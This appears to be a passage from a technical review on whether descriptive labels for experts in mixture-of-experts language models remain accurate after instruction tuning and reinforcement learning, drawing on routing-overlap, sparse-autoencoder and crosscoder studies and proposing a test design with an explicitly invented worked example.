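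A constant degree of specialization doesn't show that experts kept their specialties either. The researchers took the most important neurons for each subject and measured how much more these sets overlapped between documents on the same subject than between subjects. During OLMoE's pretraining, this difference stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points, but the neuron rankings changed so much that the first and last had a correlation of only 0.337. OLMoE was equally specialized throughout, but in different neurons. In Instella, the difference stayed at about 48 to 49 points through tuning. This suggests that specialization survived, but a label still holds only if the same expert keeps the same specialty.

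Xue and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenMoE's routing became stable early in pretraining. This would make it more plausible that labels survive instruction tuning, since the router would have stopped changing long before tuning began. But *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* finds a rank correlation of only 0.190 between expert usage in OpenMoE at 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. Small changes among experts with nearly equal usage could explain part of the low correlation, and the router could still send most words to the same experts while their usage ranks change. Even so, it would be unwise to keep labels on the assumption that routing stabilizes early.

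### Why both neuron results can be true

Much of the difference between the Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 in Qwen and the rank correlation above 0.85 in Instella comes from the measures. The rank correlation covers every neuron in a layer, including the many that are unimportant in both checkpoints. Jaccard similarity compares the sets of neurons above a threshold, so a neuron counts as lost even if it only slips from just above the threshold to just below it.

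If the importance scores from two checkpoints follow a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve) with a rank correlation of 0.853, the Instella figure, the top tenths of neurons at the two checkpoints share about 64 percent of their members. That is a Jaccard similarity of 0.47, within the range that Zhang and colleagues found. The OLMoE correlation of 0.972 would give a similarity of about 0.73. The two studies could therefore have measured similar amounts of change, although these conversions depend on the assumed distribution and on the choice of a tenth.

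The amount of text also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues chose a new set of neurons for each instruction, which may be a single sentence. In such a short text, firing on one more or one fewer token can move a neuron into or out of the set. The other study pooled 64 documents of up to 2,048 tokens before ranking anything, so chance differences in wording had less effect.

The models and training recipes also differ. On the same measure, Instella changed much more than OLMoE during supervised fine-tuning, so no single figure describes the effect of instruction tuning on all models. Someone with labels for Qwen cannot assume that its experts are as stable as OLMoE's.

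Neither study tests whether an old description still fits an expert. An expert's importance ranking could stay the same after its role changed, or fall sharply while its label remained accurate. Both studies also leave out the chat format to some degree. The OLMoE and Instella texts had no chat template, so any new role an expert had taken on for template markers would not show up.

### Which tokens the experts run on

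Lee and colleagues compared the selected experts token by token, which is a closer test of what a label claims about routing. They tuned the base version of Moonlight-16B-A3B, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts, on 20,000 pairs of requests and answers about code, then ran both checkpoints on held-out text from the same collection. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the two checkpoints' selections overlapped by 48.2 percent, so about three of the six experts selected for a token in a given layer had changed. Random selection would give an overlap of 9.4 percent, and the overlap corrected for chance is 0.43.

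The correlation of 0.92 in Qwen would not suggest so many changed selections. The results differ partly because changes on different tokens can cancel out in usage totals, and partly because Lee and colleagues tested the same kind of text they had trained on, where tuning is likely to have the largest effect. Their checkpoints are also experiments trained on one subject, so 48 percent is not an estimate for a released chat model. Some of the changes may be swaps between experts that were almost tied. Still, the result shows that tuning on a modest number of examples can replace about half of the selections, which is enough to make many labels doubtful as descriptions of routing until someone retests them.

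The main purpose of the study was to find out whether tuning works better when it keeps routing close to the base checkpoint. For each training example, the team ran the original model and averaged its routing probabilities, separately for the request and the answer. During tuning, they added a bias to the router's scores in favour of the experts with high averages:

new scores = z + β b

Here z is the vector of scores, b is the logarithm of the averages minus its mean over the experts, and β sets the strength of the bias. The team limited very high and very low averages before taking the logarithm. They call the method Router Prior Bias. The router can still learn and choose different experts for different tokens, and the team removes the bias before testing.

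In an alternative called Router-L2, the team penalized changes to the router's weights directly. This is the penalty, averaged over layers, with P for the base router and P' for the router in training:

penalty = λ ‖P' − P‖²

Neither method made routing on code noticeably more like the base. The overlap was 48.1 percent with Router Prior Bias and 48.6 percent with Router-L2, against 48.2 percent without either. If the penalty did keep the router's weights close to their old values, most of the change in routing must have come from changes in the router's input h. That would agree with the evidence from merged models, in which a changed input accounted for most changed selections. A developer's claim to have anchored the router is therefore not enough to justify keeping base labels.

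Anchoring improved Moonlight's performance. After training on mathematics, its accuracy on mathematics tests was 45.8 percent with Router Prior Bias and 29.4 percent without it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, anchoring had no advantage over ordinary tuning, and after training on code, the model without anchoring had the highest average score.

As a control, Lee and colleagues grouped experts that often run on the same tokens, then shuffled the bias within each group, so that it often favoured the wrong expert from the right group. Shuffling lowered Moonlight's average score only from 28.3 to 27.2 after mathematics training and from 39.6 to 39.0 after code training. The benefit of anchoring therefore does not seem to depend on keeping each expert in its old role. Because labels describe individual experts, better performance from anchoring should not increase confidence in the labels.

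Similarity to the base can also be misleading when measured by groups of experts. In another control, the team shuffled the bias across all experts in a layer and forced every token in a request or answer to use the experts that the shuffled bias favoured. After mathematics training, the groups resembled those in the base checkpoint slightly more than they did with Router Prior Bias (0.642 against 0.631, where 1 means identical groups), but the average score was 3.6.

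### Load balancing and continued pretraining

The tuning recipe affects routing even when the training data stay the same. In the Moonlight experiments, the overlap on code was only 39 percent with the load-balancing loss, which pushes the router to move tokens for reasons unrelated to the task. Lee and colleagues report that developers' tools increasingly avoid this effect. NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge has settings without the loss, and Unsloth, another tuning tool, turns off router training.

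Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, found a similar effect when they adapted models to Hebrew. They used continued pretraining, in which a base checkpoint learns to predict more ordinary text, in this case about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. The assignment of tokens to experts stayed closer to the original when they trained without a load-balancing loss, which encourages broader use of experts. A coefficient of 0.02 for this loss made training unstable, so they chose 0.002. Their routing results therefore reflect both the new text and the load-balancing loss.

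The study compares how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes Hebrew and English versions of the same passages, mostly from TED talks. It leaves out template markers and other special tokens. If a and b are an expert's average routing probabilities on Hebrew and English, its language preference is

preference = (a − b) / (a + b)

Bar Joseph and colleagues call an expert "shared" if this value lies between −0.1 and 0.1. They count 56 shared experts out of 128 in the base checkpoint and 87 after continued pretraining. The number also rises, from 67 to 85, in a version of the same base model that another team had trained further on Japanese text.

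The team averaged each expert number's preference over all 48 layers, so these are not counts of real experts. Expert 17 in one layer has no connection with expert 17 in the next. If one strongly prefers Hebrew and the other strongly prefers English, their average may fall in the shared range even though neither expert is shared. The rise in the counts still suggests that language preferences weakened overall, but it doesn't show which experts lost a preference or how many labels would fail. Labels that name a language would be the obvious ones to retest first.

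For Japanese, the researchers also examined a version that had supervised fine-tuning without continued pretraining. In the base model, Japanese tokens use a much narrower range of experts in the deepest layers than in the middle ones. Continued pretraining largely removed this concentration. Supervised fine-tuning alone slightly broadened expert use in the middle layers but left it almost unchanged in the deepest layers.

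The comparison measures only how evenly the model uses its experts, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning leaves deep experts unchanged. A layer could switch from one narrow group of experts to a completely different one and keep the same score. The two Japanese versions also came from different developers, who used different data and settings, so the type of training may not be the only cause of the difference.

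A second model in the study, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, had 94 shared experts by the same count before training, 123 after supervised fine-tuning on the Hebrew and English collection, and 127 after continued pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of the change. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on routing. It is worth checking what text the stage used, how much there was, and whether the load-balancing loss was on.

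This matters for models that people adapt from a published base. A chat model for Japanese or Hebrew may have had many billions of tokens of continued pretraining before instruction tuning, so labels from the original base have to hold through both stages. If the developer has published the checkpoint between the two stages, testing the labels on it would show which stage made them fail. New labels made from that checkpoint would only have to hold through instruction tuning.

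### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually updates the weights many times, and each update can change the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 percent of the experts selected for the same answer differed after each update. The model selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so about 38 of the 384 selections per token changed each time.

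The 10 percent figure for a single update can't be converted into an overlap between the base and final checkpoints. If every update replaced a new, random 10 percent of the selections, about half of the original ones would be gone after seven updates, but real changes may not accumulate this way. An expert that is almost tied with another can drop out after one update and return after the next, so the net change over a whole run could be much smaller than the sum of its steps. Part of the 10 percent may also come from rounding differences between runs.

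The final stage of the later OLMoE, which is also reinforcement learning, left the importance rankings of neurons and experts almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.999. This is compatible with the Qwen result, because the experts most likely to change are those the router selects by a narrow margin, and their low routing weights limit their contribution to the output. Many of these selections could therefore change while the importance rankings stay stable. The learning rates and length of training may also differ.

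Changes in which experts are selected also cause practical problems during reinforcement learning. Each update depends on the ratio of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. If different experts run, this ratio can change sharply for reasons unrelated to the reward. Qwen's developers first used routing replay, which makes the new model use the experts that the old one selected. They later replaced the ratios for single tokens with one ratio for the whole answer, and training was stable without replay. They thought replay had also limited how much of the model's capacity training could use, so the newer method leaves the router freer to change.

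Replay does not protect labels as freezing an expert would, because it fixes the selection of experts only while the model learns from an answer. The selected experts' weights still change, and the router chooses again when the model writes its next answer. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses replay to encourage new choices. Its method samples alternative experts while the model writes, then replays them during the update so that they learn from the result. An expert could then be trained on tokens that the base router would never have sent it, which would make its old label a less reliable guide to both its routing and its output.

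## What the transfer of dictionary features suggests

Researchers have studied how instruction tuning affects dictionary features more closely than how it affects expert labels. Since 2024 they have applied sparse autoencoders trained on a base checkpoint to the instruct checkpoint, mostly in dense models, and the autoencoders often still work. Because a router computes its scores from the same kind of activation that an autoencoder decomposes, this result seems to be a reason to expect expert labels to survive too. The strength of that reason depends on what "still work" means and on how closely an expert resembles a dictionary feature.

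### Swapping autoencoders between checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation x from a constant vector b and the features' directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its strength aⱼ:

x̂ = b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

To splice the autoencoder into a model, an experimenter replaces x with x̂ at one layer and lets the remaining layers finish the prediction.

In 2024, researchers tried this with three pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, they used text from the Pile to train one autoencoder on a middle layer of the base model and another on a middle layer of the chat model. They then spliced each autoencoder into both models. The Mistral-7B results below exclude a few activations with extreme lengths.

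| Autoencoder trained on | Spliced into | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 98.71% | 68.1% | 95 |
| base | chat | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| chat | chat | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| chat | base | 96.82% | 52.6% | 72 |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss L with the spliced autoencoder to its loss when the activation is set to zero:

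loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

For the base autoencoder in the chat model, this is (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85 percent. Explained variance ignores predictions and measures how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, where x̄ is the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The base autoencoder works as well in the chat model as in the base model when judged by loss, but the share of variance it leaves unexplained grows from 31.9 to 39.1 percent. One reason for the difference is that the loss measure uses a baseline of 10.37, which is the loss Mistral would get by guessing evenly among its 32,000 tokens. Almost any sensible reconstruction looks good against that baseline. In absolute terms, splicing in the base autoencoder adds 0.10 to the chat model's loss, while the chat model's own autoencoder adds 0.08.

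The other reason is that the loss reflects only errors that affect the next token on this text, while explained variance reflects errors in every direction. If tuning moved activations along directions that hardly matter for predicting Pile text, explained variance would fall and the loss would stay the same. In the smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B pair, the autoencoders rank differently on the two measures: the base autoencoder recovered more of the chat model's loss than the chat autoencoder did (97.64 against 95.75 percent) but explained much less of the variance (59.2 against 76.1 percent).

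Explained variance is more relevant to expert labels than recovered loss, though neither measures routing. The merged versions of OLMoE showed that a layer can run different experts with little change in its output, so recovered loss can be high even when much of the routing has changed.

The type of text also matters. The base autoencoder's explained variance fell from 60.9 percent on Pile text to 49.7 percent on answers that Mistral's chat version had written to about 50 instructions. The chat autoencoder reached only 54.4 percent on the same answers, so changing the text lowered explained variance more than using the base autoencoder instead of the chat one.

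In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found the same order of effects in six pairs of dense models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Running the base model on chat conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3 percent. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss of quality at either step, which the team attributes to the many conversations in their pretraining data. Labels from the later OLMoE base checkpoint might transfer better for a similar reason, since its pretraining also included instructions.

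### Where the transfer fails

The researchers left out about 0.2 percent of the activations in Mistral's chat version. Nearly all of these come from newlines or the marker that starts a text, and their vectors are far longer than the rest. Including them lowers the base autoencoder's explained variance in the chat model from 60.9 to 32.2 percent and raises its mean squared error from 1,327 to over 724,000. Chat templates add markers and newlines around every message, so the autoencoder could fail to reconstruct activations more often in chat than it did on Pile text.

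With Gemma v1 2B, the transfer failed on ordinary tokens as well. Splicing the base model's autoencoder into the chat model raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The explained variance was about −1,500 percent, which means the squared error was about 16 times what it would be from always guessing the average activation. The number of active features per token rose from 39 to 219. The chat model's weights are unusually far from the base model's, which probably explains the failure. Comparing the weights of two checkpoints is easy, so it is a sensible first check before reusing anything made on the base model.

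Transfer may also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of generating text from left to right. Autoencoders from the base and instruct models behaved alike in five layers between layer 1 and layer 23, but had clearly different effects on the loss in layer 27, the deepest tested. The Mistral experiment used a middle layer, and Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than about three quarters of the way through each model. There is therefore little evidence of successful transfer in final layers, and the label about closing LaTeX environments belongs to an expert in OLMoE's final layer.

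Repairing a base autoencoder takes little training. The researchers trained the Mistral autoencoder on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch. Even with the extreme activations included, its explained variance rose to 65.4 percent, close to the 69.4 percent of the chat model's own autoencoder.

### Whether the same features are active

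A good reconstruction shows that the base features can be combined to approximate the chat model's activations, but it does not show whether each feature is still active on the tokens given in its description.

Other researchers tested this feature by feature. They ran about 256,000 tokens through Mistral-7B and a version tuned on mathematics, applied the same base autoencoder to both, and correlated each feature's strengths across the tokens:

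similarity of feature j = corr(aⱼ(x), aⱼ(x'))

Here x and x' are the two models' activations for the same token. The average over 1,000 features was 0.958. In a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned on Python code, the average was 0.39, but about a tenth of the features still scored above 0.8. So some features can keep their pattern of activity even when the autoencoder as a whole no longer works.

A correlation of 0.958 is the best evidence so far that descriptions of individual features carry over to the tuned model. But high activations dominate a correlation, so a feature could gain or lose many weak activations without lowering it much. The correlation was also measured on the kind of text the autoencoder had been trained on, and the tuned model might use the same features differently on mathematics.

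The researchers also compared the tokens that each feature promotes, and found similarities of 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. They later realised that these figures are not very informative. The autoencoder's directions are the same in both comparisons, so the result can change only if tuning altered the unembedding. The corresponding test on an expert would be informative, because tuning can change the expert's output.

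Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens that tuning affected most, which were those where the two checkpoints' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17 percent of tokens in a typical model, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per token, the two checkpoints had between 18 and 67 in common.

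The team also compared the autoencoder's error with the distance between the checkpoints:

explained ratio = ‖x' − x̂'‖² / ‖x' − x‖²

with both parts averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction of the chat activation is closer to it than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The base features therefore captured part of what tuning had changed, but often by means of different features from those active in the base model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. On their account, tuning keeps the directions and changes when the model uses them.

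Their measurements probably overstate the drift somewhat. The team argues that low overlap must reflect real changes because the autoencoder works well, with errors only 7 to 9 percent higher. But those percentages cover all tokens, most of which had hardly moved. On the selected tokens, the remaining error is as much as 70 percent of the change. The paper also has no baseline for how many features would change after a slight disturbance to an activation within a single model. The autoencoder keeps only the 100 strongest features, so some of the changes may be swaps between features that were nearly tied, as can happen in a router.

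The team's study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B supports the idea of drift more firmly. For each checkpoint separately, they ranked the base autoencoder's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same. Changing the chat model's activations along the features found in the chat checkpoint strongly affected how often it refused, while changing them along the features found in the base checkpoint had a much weaker effect. Some base features had acquired a role in refusal that nobody could have described from the base model's behaviour on those requests. The equivalent for an expert would be a label that still describes its role in ordinary text accurately but omits its role in refusals.

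### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of base features. A crosscoder can also learn new ones, and researchers usually identify them by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

The value is 0 for a feature with no direction in the chat model, 0.5 for one whose directions have equal length in both models, and 1 for one with no direction in the base model. Early crosscoders produced a distinct group of features near 1, which looked like concepts the model learned during tuning.

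Many of these features were artefacts of the training method, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. To keep the number of active features low, the original method adds a penalty for each feature:

penalty = aⱼ (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Suppose both models represent a concept, but the base model represents it more weakly. Giving the feature a direction in the base model would improve the reconstruction there only slightly, and the penalty can outweigh that benefit. Training then shrinks the base direction to zero, so the feature wrongly appears new. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

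The other error, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when both models represent the concept equally strongly. If a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together have penalties of 1 each, which also add up to 2. Because the totals are equal, the training objective doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may split one old concept into two features, with the chat-only feature wrongly appearing to be new.

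To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of a supposedly new feature and calculate how much of it is present in the base model's activations. They do this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, then divide each result by the corresponding figure for the chat model. High ratios mean that the concept was already in the base model. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method identified as chat-only failed this check.

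The correction, BatchTopK, removes the penalty and allows a fixed average number of active features per token. A concept split in two then uses two of those features where a shared feature would use one, so training discourages splitting. Most of the features still classed as chat-only are in fact specific to the chat model. They include features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal.

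Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour, using the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the corrected crosscoder. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, adding the more chat-specific half of these features closed 50 percent of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6 percent.

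About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, and 67 percent had at least a third of their activity there. Predictions made with the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else came at least as close to the chat model's predictions as those made with the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of what instruction tuning adds therefore appears on template tokens, which ordinary text does not contain. This is encouraging for the use of base labels on ordinary text, but the labels are likely to miss whatever the experts now do on the template.

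Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different tokens, so their results are compatible with feature drift. A direction that looks new in the crosscoder might be one that a base autoencoder would build from several old features. The distinction matters for theories of fine-tuning, but in either case, a description of when base features are active would be out of date for some chat text.

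### Crosscoders on models with experts

Few crosscoder studies include mixture-of-experts models, and most of these studies compare models that do not share a base checkpoint. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with a dense reasoning model from DeepSeek. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small five-layer models from scratch, one with experts and one without.

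In the small models, a standard crosscoder counted many features as shared because their directions had similar lengths in both models, even though the directions were almost unrelated. An improved version still counted some features as shared when their two directions were exactly opposite. This problem should be less serious for a base checkpoint and its instruct checkpoint, because their activations start out the same. But Δ compares only lengths, so anyone who uses it to argue that a feature survived tuning should also report the cosine similarity of the feature's two directions.

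The study closest to the question of expert labels is *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* by Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026). They tuned three models to follow preferences stated in a system message, such as a formal style or explanations for beginners. They first trained only the routers, then only the experts that the new routers selected most often. For each model, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on one middle layer, chosen mainly because its routing had changed the most.

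| Model | Layer | Features specific to the personalized model | All features | Detection F1 of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 | 111 | 65,536 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25 | 157 | 65,536 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 15 | 132 | 131,072 | 0.70 |

Fewer than 0.25 percent of the features were specific to the personalized model, even in layers where routing changed a lot. In OLMoE and Qwen3, more than 80 percent of these features were active mainly on the system message, similar to the concentration on template tokens in Gemma. The descriptions fitted the highest activations best, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.88. They fitted lower activations less well, a weakness they share with expert labels written from peak activations.

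The 99.75 percent figure is not an estimate of how many expert labels would survive instruction tuning. Islam and colleagues began with instruct models and updated only some of the experts, so their training was narrower than the step from base to instruct. They counted a feature as specific only if Δ was at least 0.9, which leaves out features that became much stronger without being new. The crosscoders also explained only 65 to 80 percent of the variance. Most importantly, a crosscoder is trained on activations that already combine the outputs of all the selected experts by addition. If expert 17 stopped producing a feature and expert 42 started producing it, the crosscoder could still count that feature as shared.

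Islam and colleagues linked features to experts by finding the experts that the router selects much more often when a feature is active. In Qwen3, for example, expert 101 in layer 25 receives 52 percent of the tokens on which a feature for the audience's level of expertise is active, whereas an average expert would receive about 6 percent. But they did this only for features specific to the personalized model, so the results do not show whether an expert kept the features it had before.

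A better way to connect features with experts comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of whole mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The autoencoder computes a feature's strength from the layer's summed output with a dot product, so the strength of an active feature i splits exactly into one part per expert:

aᵢ = cᵢ + Σ pⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(h))

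where wᵢ and cᵢ are the autoencoder's weights and constant for that feature, and j now numbers the experts.

Zhuo and colleagues discarded negative parts, calculated each expert's share of the rest and averaged the shares over a large corpus. In each of the three layers they examined, more than half of the features had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20 percent, and 85 to 93 percent had one or two. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature averaged 51 percent of the total, while the largest routing weight averaged 23 percent. One expert in that layer mostly contributes to features for Java and Android, and another to features for front-end web code.

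These shares describe one checkpoint. Calculating them for a base checkpoint and its instruct checkpoint with the same autoencoder would show whether the Java features still come from the same expert. Until someone does that, we can't conclude from a feature surviving tuning that an expert kept its role in producing it.

### From features to experts

The argument that labels should survive because features do has four steps:

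1. Instruction tuning moves activations only slightly.
2. A description of a feature made on the base checkpoint therefore still fits.
3. Routers calculate their scores from those activations, so they still select the same experts.
4. A label made on the base checkpoint therefore still describes its expert.

Activations stay close to the base model's in many tuned models, but describing them as "slightly" changed can be misleading. In the mathematics version of Mistral, the average cosine similarity with the base activations was 0.965. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.965), or about 26 percent, of their length. At the cut-off of 0.9 that Galichin and colleagues used, the difference is 45 percent. The average similarity between Gemma v1 2B and its Python version was 0.67, so those activations had clearly not stayed close. These figures all come from dense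 models. In a mixture-of-experts model, changed expert selections in early layers could move later activations further for the same amount of training.

Close activations make it plausible that feature descriptions carry over, but good reconstruction cannot prove it. For example, an autoencoder might have a feature described as "closing brackets" in direction (1, 0) and another described as "items in a list" in direction (0, 1). If tuning moves the activation for closing brackets from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the autoencoder still reconstructs it perfectly, but both descriptions are now wrong. Real changes are rarely this simple, but the low overlap in active features suggests that milder versions happen on the tokens that tuning affects most. The high correlations in Mistral suggest that such changes are uncommon elsewhere, at least for a feature's strongest activations.

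The inference from activations to routing is weaker because an expert is either selected or not, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction gets gradually worse as activations move. Routing could be more stable than the features if tuning moved OLMoE's activations in a random direction, because only about 3 percent of the squared distance would fall within the 63 dimensions that affect how the router ranks experts. But tuning doesn't move activations at random, and in Moonlight, only about half of the selected experts were the same in the base checkpoint and the version tuned on code. This is direct evidence about routing, so it should count for more than any inference from autoencoders in dense models.

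The analogy also looks less favourable when it uses comparable measures. The closest counterpart to routing overlap is the share of active features that two checkpoints have in common. Reconstruction quality is closer to a measure of whether the layer's total output stayed the same.

Even perfectly stable routing would not show that an expert's label still holds, because instruction tuning normally retrains the expert itself. An autoencoder is separate from the model, and experimenters keep its weights fixed while the model changes, so a feature's direction stays the same by design. Using a fixed autoencoder on the instruct checkpoint is therefore like running the old expert on new inputs, which cannot show what the retrained expert does with them.

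The Mistral autoencoder that the researchers trained further on chat activations is a closer parallel to an expert. Like an expert, it started from base weights and kept its numbering while those weights changed. The researchers measured its reconstruction and sparsity but didn't check whether its features still fitted their old descriptions. That check would require little training and would be better evidence about expert labels than the transfer of a fixed autoencoder.

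The analogy still gives modest support to one part of a label. If activations have stayed close, the label's description of the expert's routing on ordinary text has a fair chance of holding, especially where the router strongly prefers the expert. RouterInterp descriptions benefit most directly, because Lasy and colleagues build them from features of the residual stream. However, feature transfer indicates only whether those features are still active, and the router may have changed how much each one favours the expert. The analogy does not support a label's claims about the expert's output or the effect of removing the expert. It also cannot be used to estimate the share of labels that survive, since no study has measured how feature transfer and label survival are related.

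A failed transfer is more useful than a successful one. If an autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs the instruct checkpoint's activations as badly as in Gemma v1 2B, the routers' inputs have probably changed too much to keep any routing label without testing it. A good reconstruction gives less reason to discard the labels in advance, but they still have to be tested.

This check can now be run on mixture-of-experts models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These autoencoders decompose the residual stream, so a feature's strength does not depend only on one layer's experts. But splicing them into the matching instruct checkpoints would still show whether the results from dense models hold for mixture-of-experts models.

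## How to test base labels on the instruct model

No published study seems to have scored labels from a base checkpoint on the instruct checkpoint trained from it, so the test below is a proposal that combines published methods. It first uses detection scores to check whether a label correctly describes the expert's routing, then checks what the expert does once it runs.

### The crossed design

A base label can score badly on the instruct checkpoint because tuning changed the expert, because the label was poor from the start, or because the instruct expert is harder to describe. To separate these causes, an experimenter can use the same method to write one set of labels from each checkpoint's activations, then score both sets on both checkpoints.

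| | Scored on base activations | Scored on instruct activations |
|---|---|---|
| Base labels | Did the labels ever fit? | Do they still fit? |
| Instruct labels | Do the new labels also fit the old experts? | How well can this method describe the new experts? |

The experimenter fills in the table twice, once for ordinary text and once for conversations in the chat template. Both checkpoints process the same tokens, so the replies in the conversations must be fixed in advance. The test passages must be new and drawn from the full range of tokens on which the expert runs. The judge, its instructions and the mix of positives and negatives should stay the same, because F1 depends on all of them.

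The judge receives each passage with some tokens highlighted, and if positives had more highlights than negatives, it could tell them apart by counting. Lasy and colleagues prevent this by drawing the number of highlights in each negative from the numbers that occur in the positives. An expert may run more often after tuning, so this step has to be repeated for each checkpoint.

Testing on chat text requires one more control. A base label written from web text may score badly on conversations only because the labelling model was given none. To check this, the experimenter can write a second base label from the base checkpoint's activations on conversations that aren't used for scoring. If this label scores well on the instruct checkpoint, the first label scored badly because of the text it was written from, and the expert's routing has probably not changed much.

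If the developer has published the checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning, it is also worth testing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that neuron importance in Instella changed little after that stage, and that the changes correlated weakly between kinds of text (medians of 0.15 and 0.18). A label that fails on the final checkpoint has therefore most likely failed by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

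### A worked example

Detection scores need a floor and a ceiling before they mean much. For the floor, the experimenter gives each expert the label of another expert in the same layer. The ceiling is the score of a fresh label written from the instruct checkpoint. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Label | Scored on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base label | base | 0.86 |
| Base label | instruct | 0.78 |
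| Fresh instruct label | instruct | 0.84 |
| Shuffled label | instruct | 0.52 |

The share of the achievable score that the base label keeps is

(0.78 − 0.52) / (0.84 − 0.52) = 0.26 / 0.32 ≈ 81 percent

The base label scores 0.86 on the base model and 0.78 on the instruct checkpoint. The ratio of these scores, 91 percent, overstates how well the label holds, because even a label for the wrong expert scores 0.52. Using this ratio would also attribute the whole drop of 0.08 to the label, although a fresh label scores only 0.84 on the instruct checkpoint, 0.02 below the base label's score on the base model.

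The remaining cell of the crossed table, the fresh instruct label's score on the base checkpoint, helps explain the loss. If that score were only 0.79, each label would fit its own checkpoint better than the other checkpoint, and the expert's use would probably have changed. If it were 0.86, the instruct label would describe the base expert as well as the base label did, and the expert may have kept its old uses and gained a few that only the instruct label mentions.

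The F1 floor depends on how broad the label is. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a broad label that leads the judge to accept 54 percent of both gets an F1 of 0.52, while a narrow one that leads it to accept 10 percent of both gets 0.17. Each label should have its own floor, which the experimenter can find by scoring the label on several other experts in the layer. Reporting the share of positives accepted minus the share of negatives accepted also helps, because this difference is zero whenever the judge can't tell the two groups apart, however many passages it accepts.

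The ceiling is only the score that one labelling method achieved. Some one-sentence labels score zero even on the checkpoint they came from, and a base label can easily beat a fresh label that poor. Writing several fresh labels per expert gives a better ceiling, and the spread of their scores shows how much of a difference between labels could be luck. The percentage is useless if the ceiling is barely above the floor. With a ceiling of 0.60 and a floor of 0.52, an error of 0.02 in the base label's score would change the percentage by 25 points.

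To avoid relabelling the whole model, the experimenter should write fresh labels only for a random sample of instruct experts and use those labels' scores as the ceiling. If the base labels held for 81 of 100 sampled experts, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. For experts outside the sample, the experimenter can still compare the base label's scores on the base and instruct models.

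Simple labels may not be worth testing, because a new one-sentence label takes a single request to a language model, while a careful test takes hundreds of judgments. Testing makes more sense when the labels depend on work that takes a lot of time or computation to repeat, such as training autoencoders or checking prompts by hand.

### Choosing the negatives

The negative examples should come from other experts in the same layer, as in the test by Herbst and colleagues, because a label has to explain why the router chose this expert over those. Negatives from another layer would make the test too easy. A vague label such as "mid-word tokens in technical terms" would easily distinguish an early-layer expert's passages from those of a late-layer expert that closes brackets, even if it did no better than chance against other experts in the same early layer.

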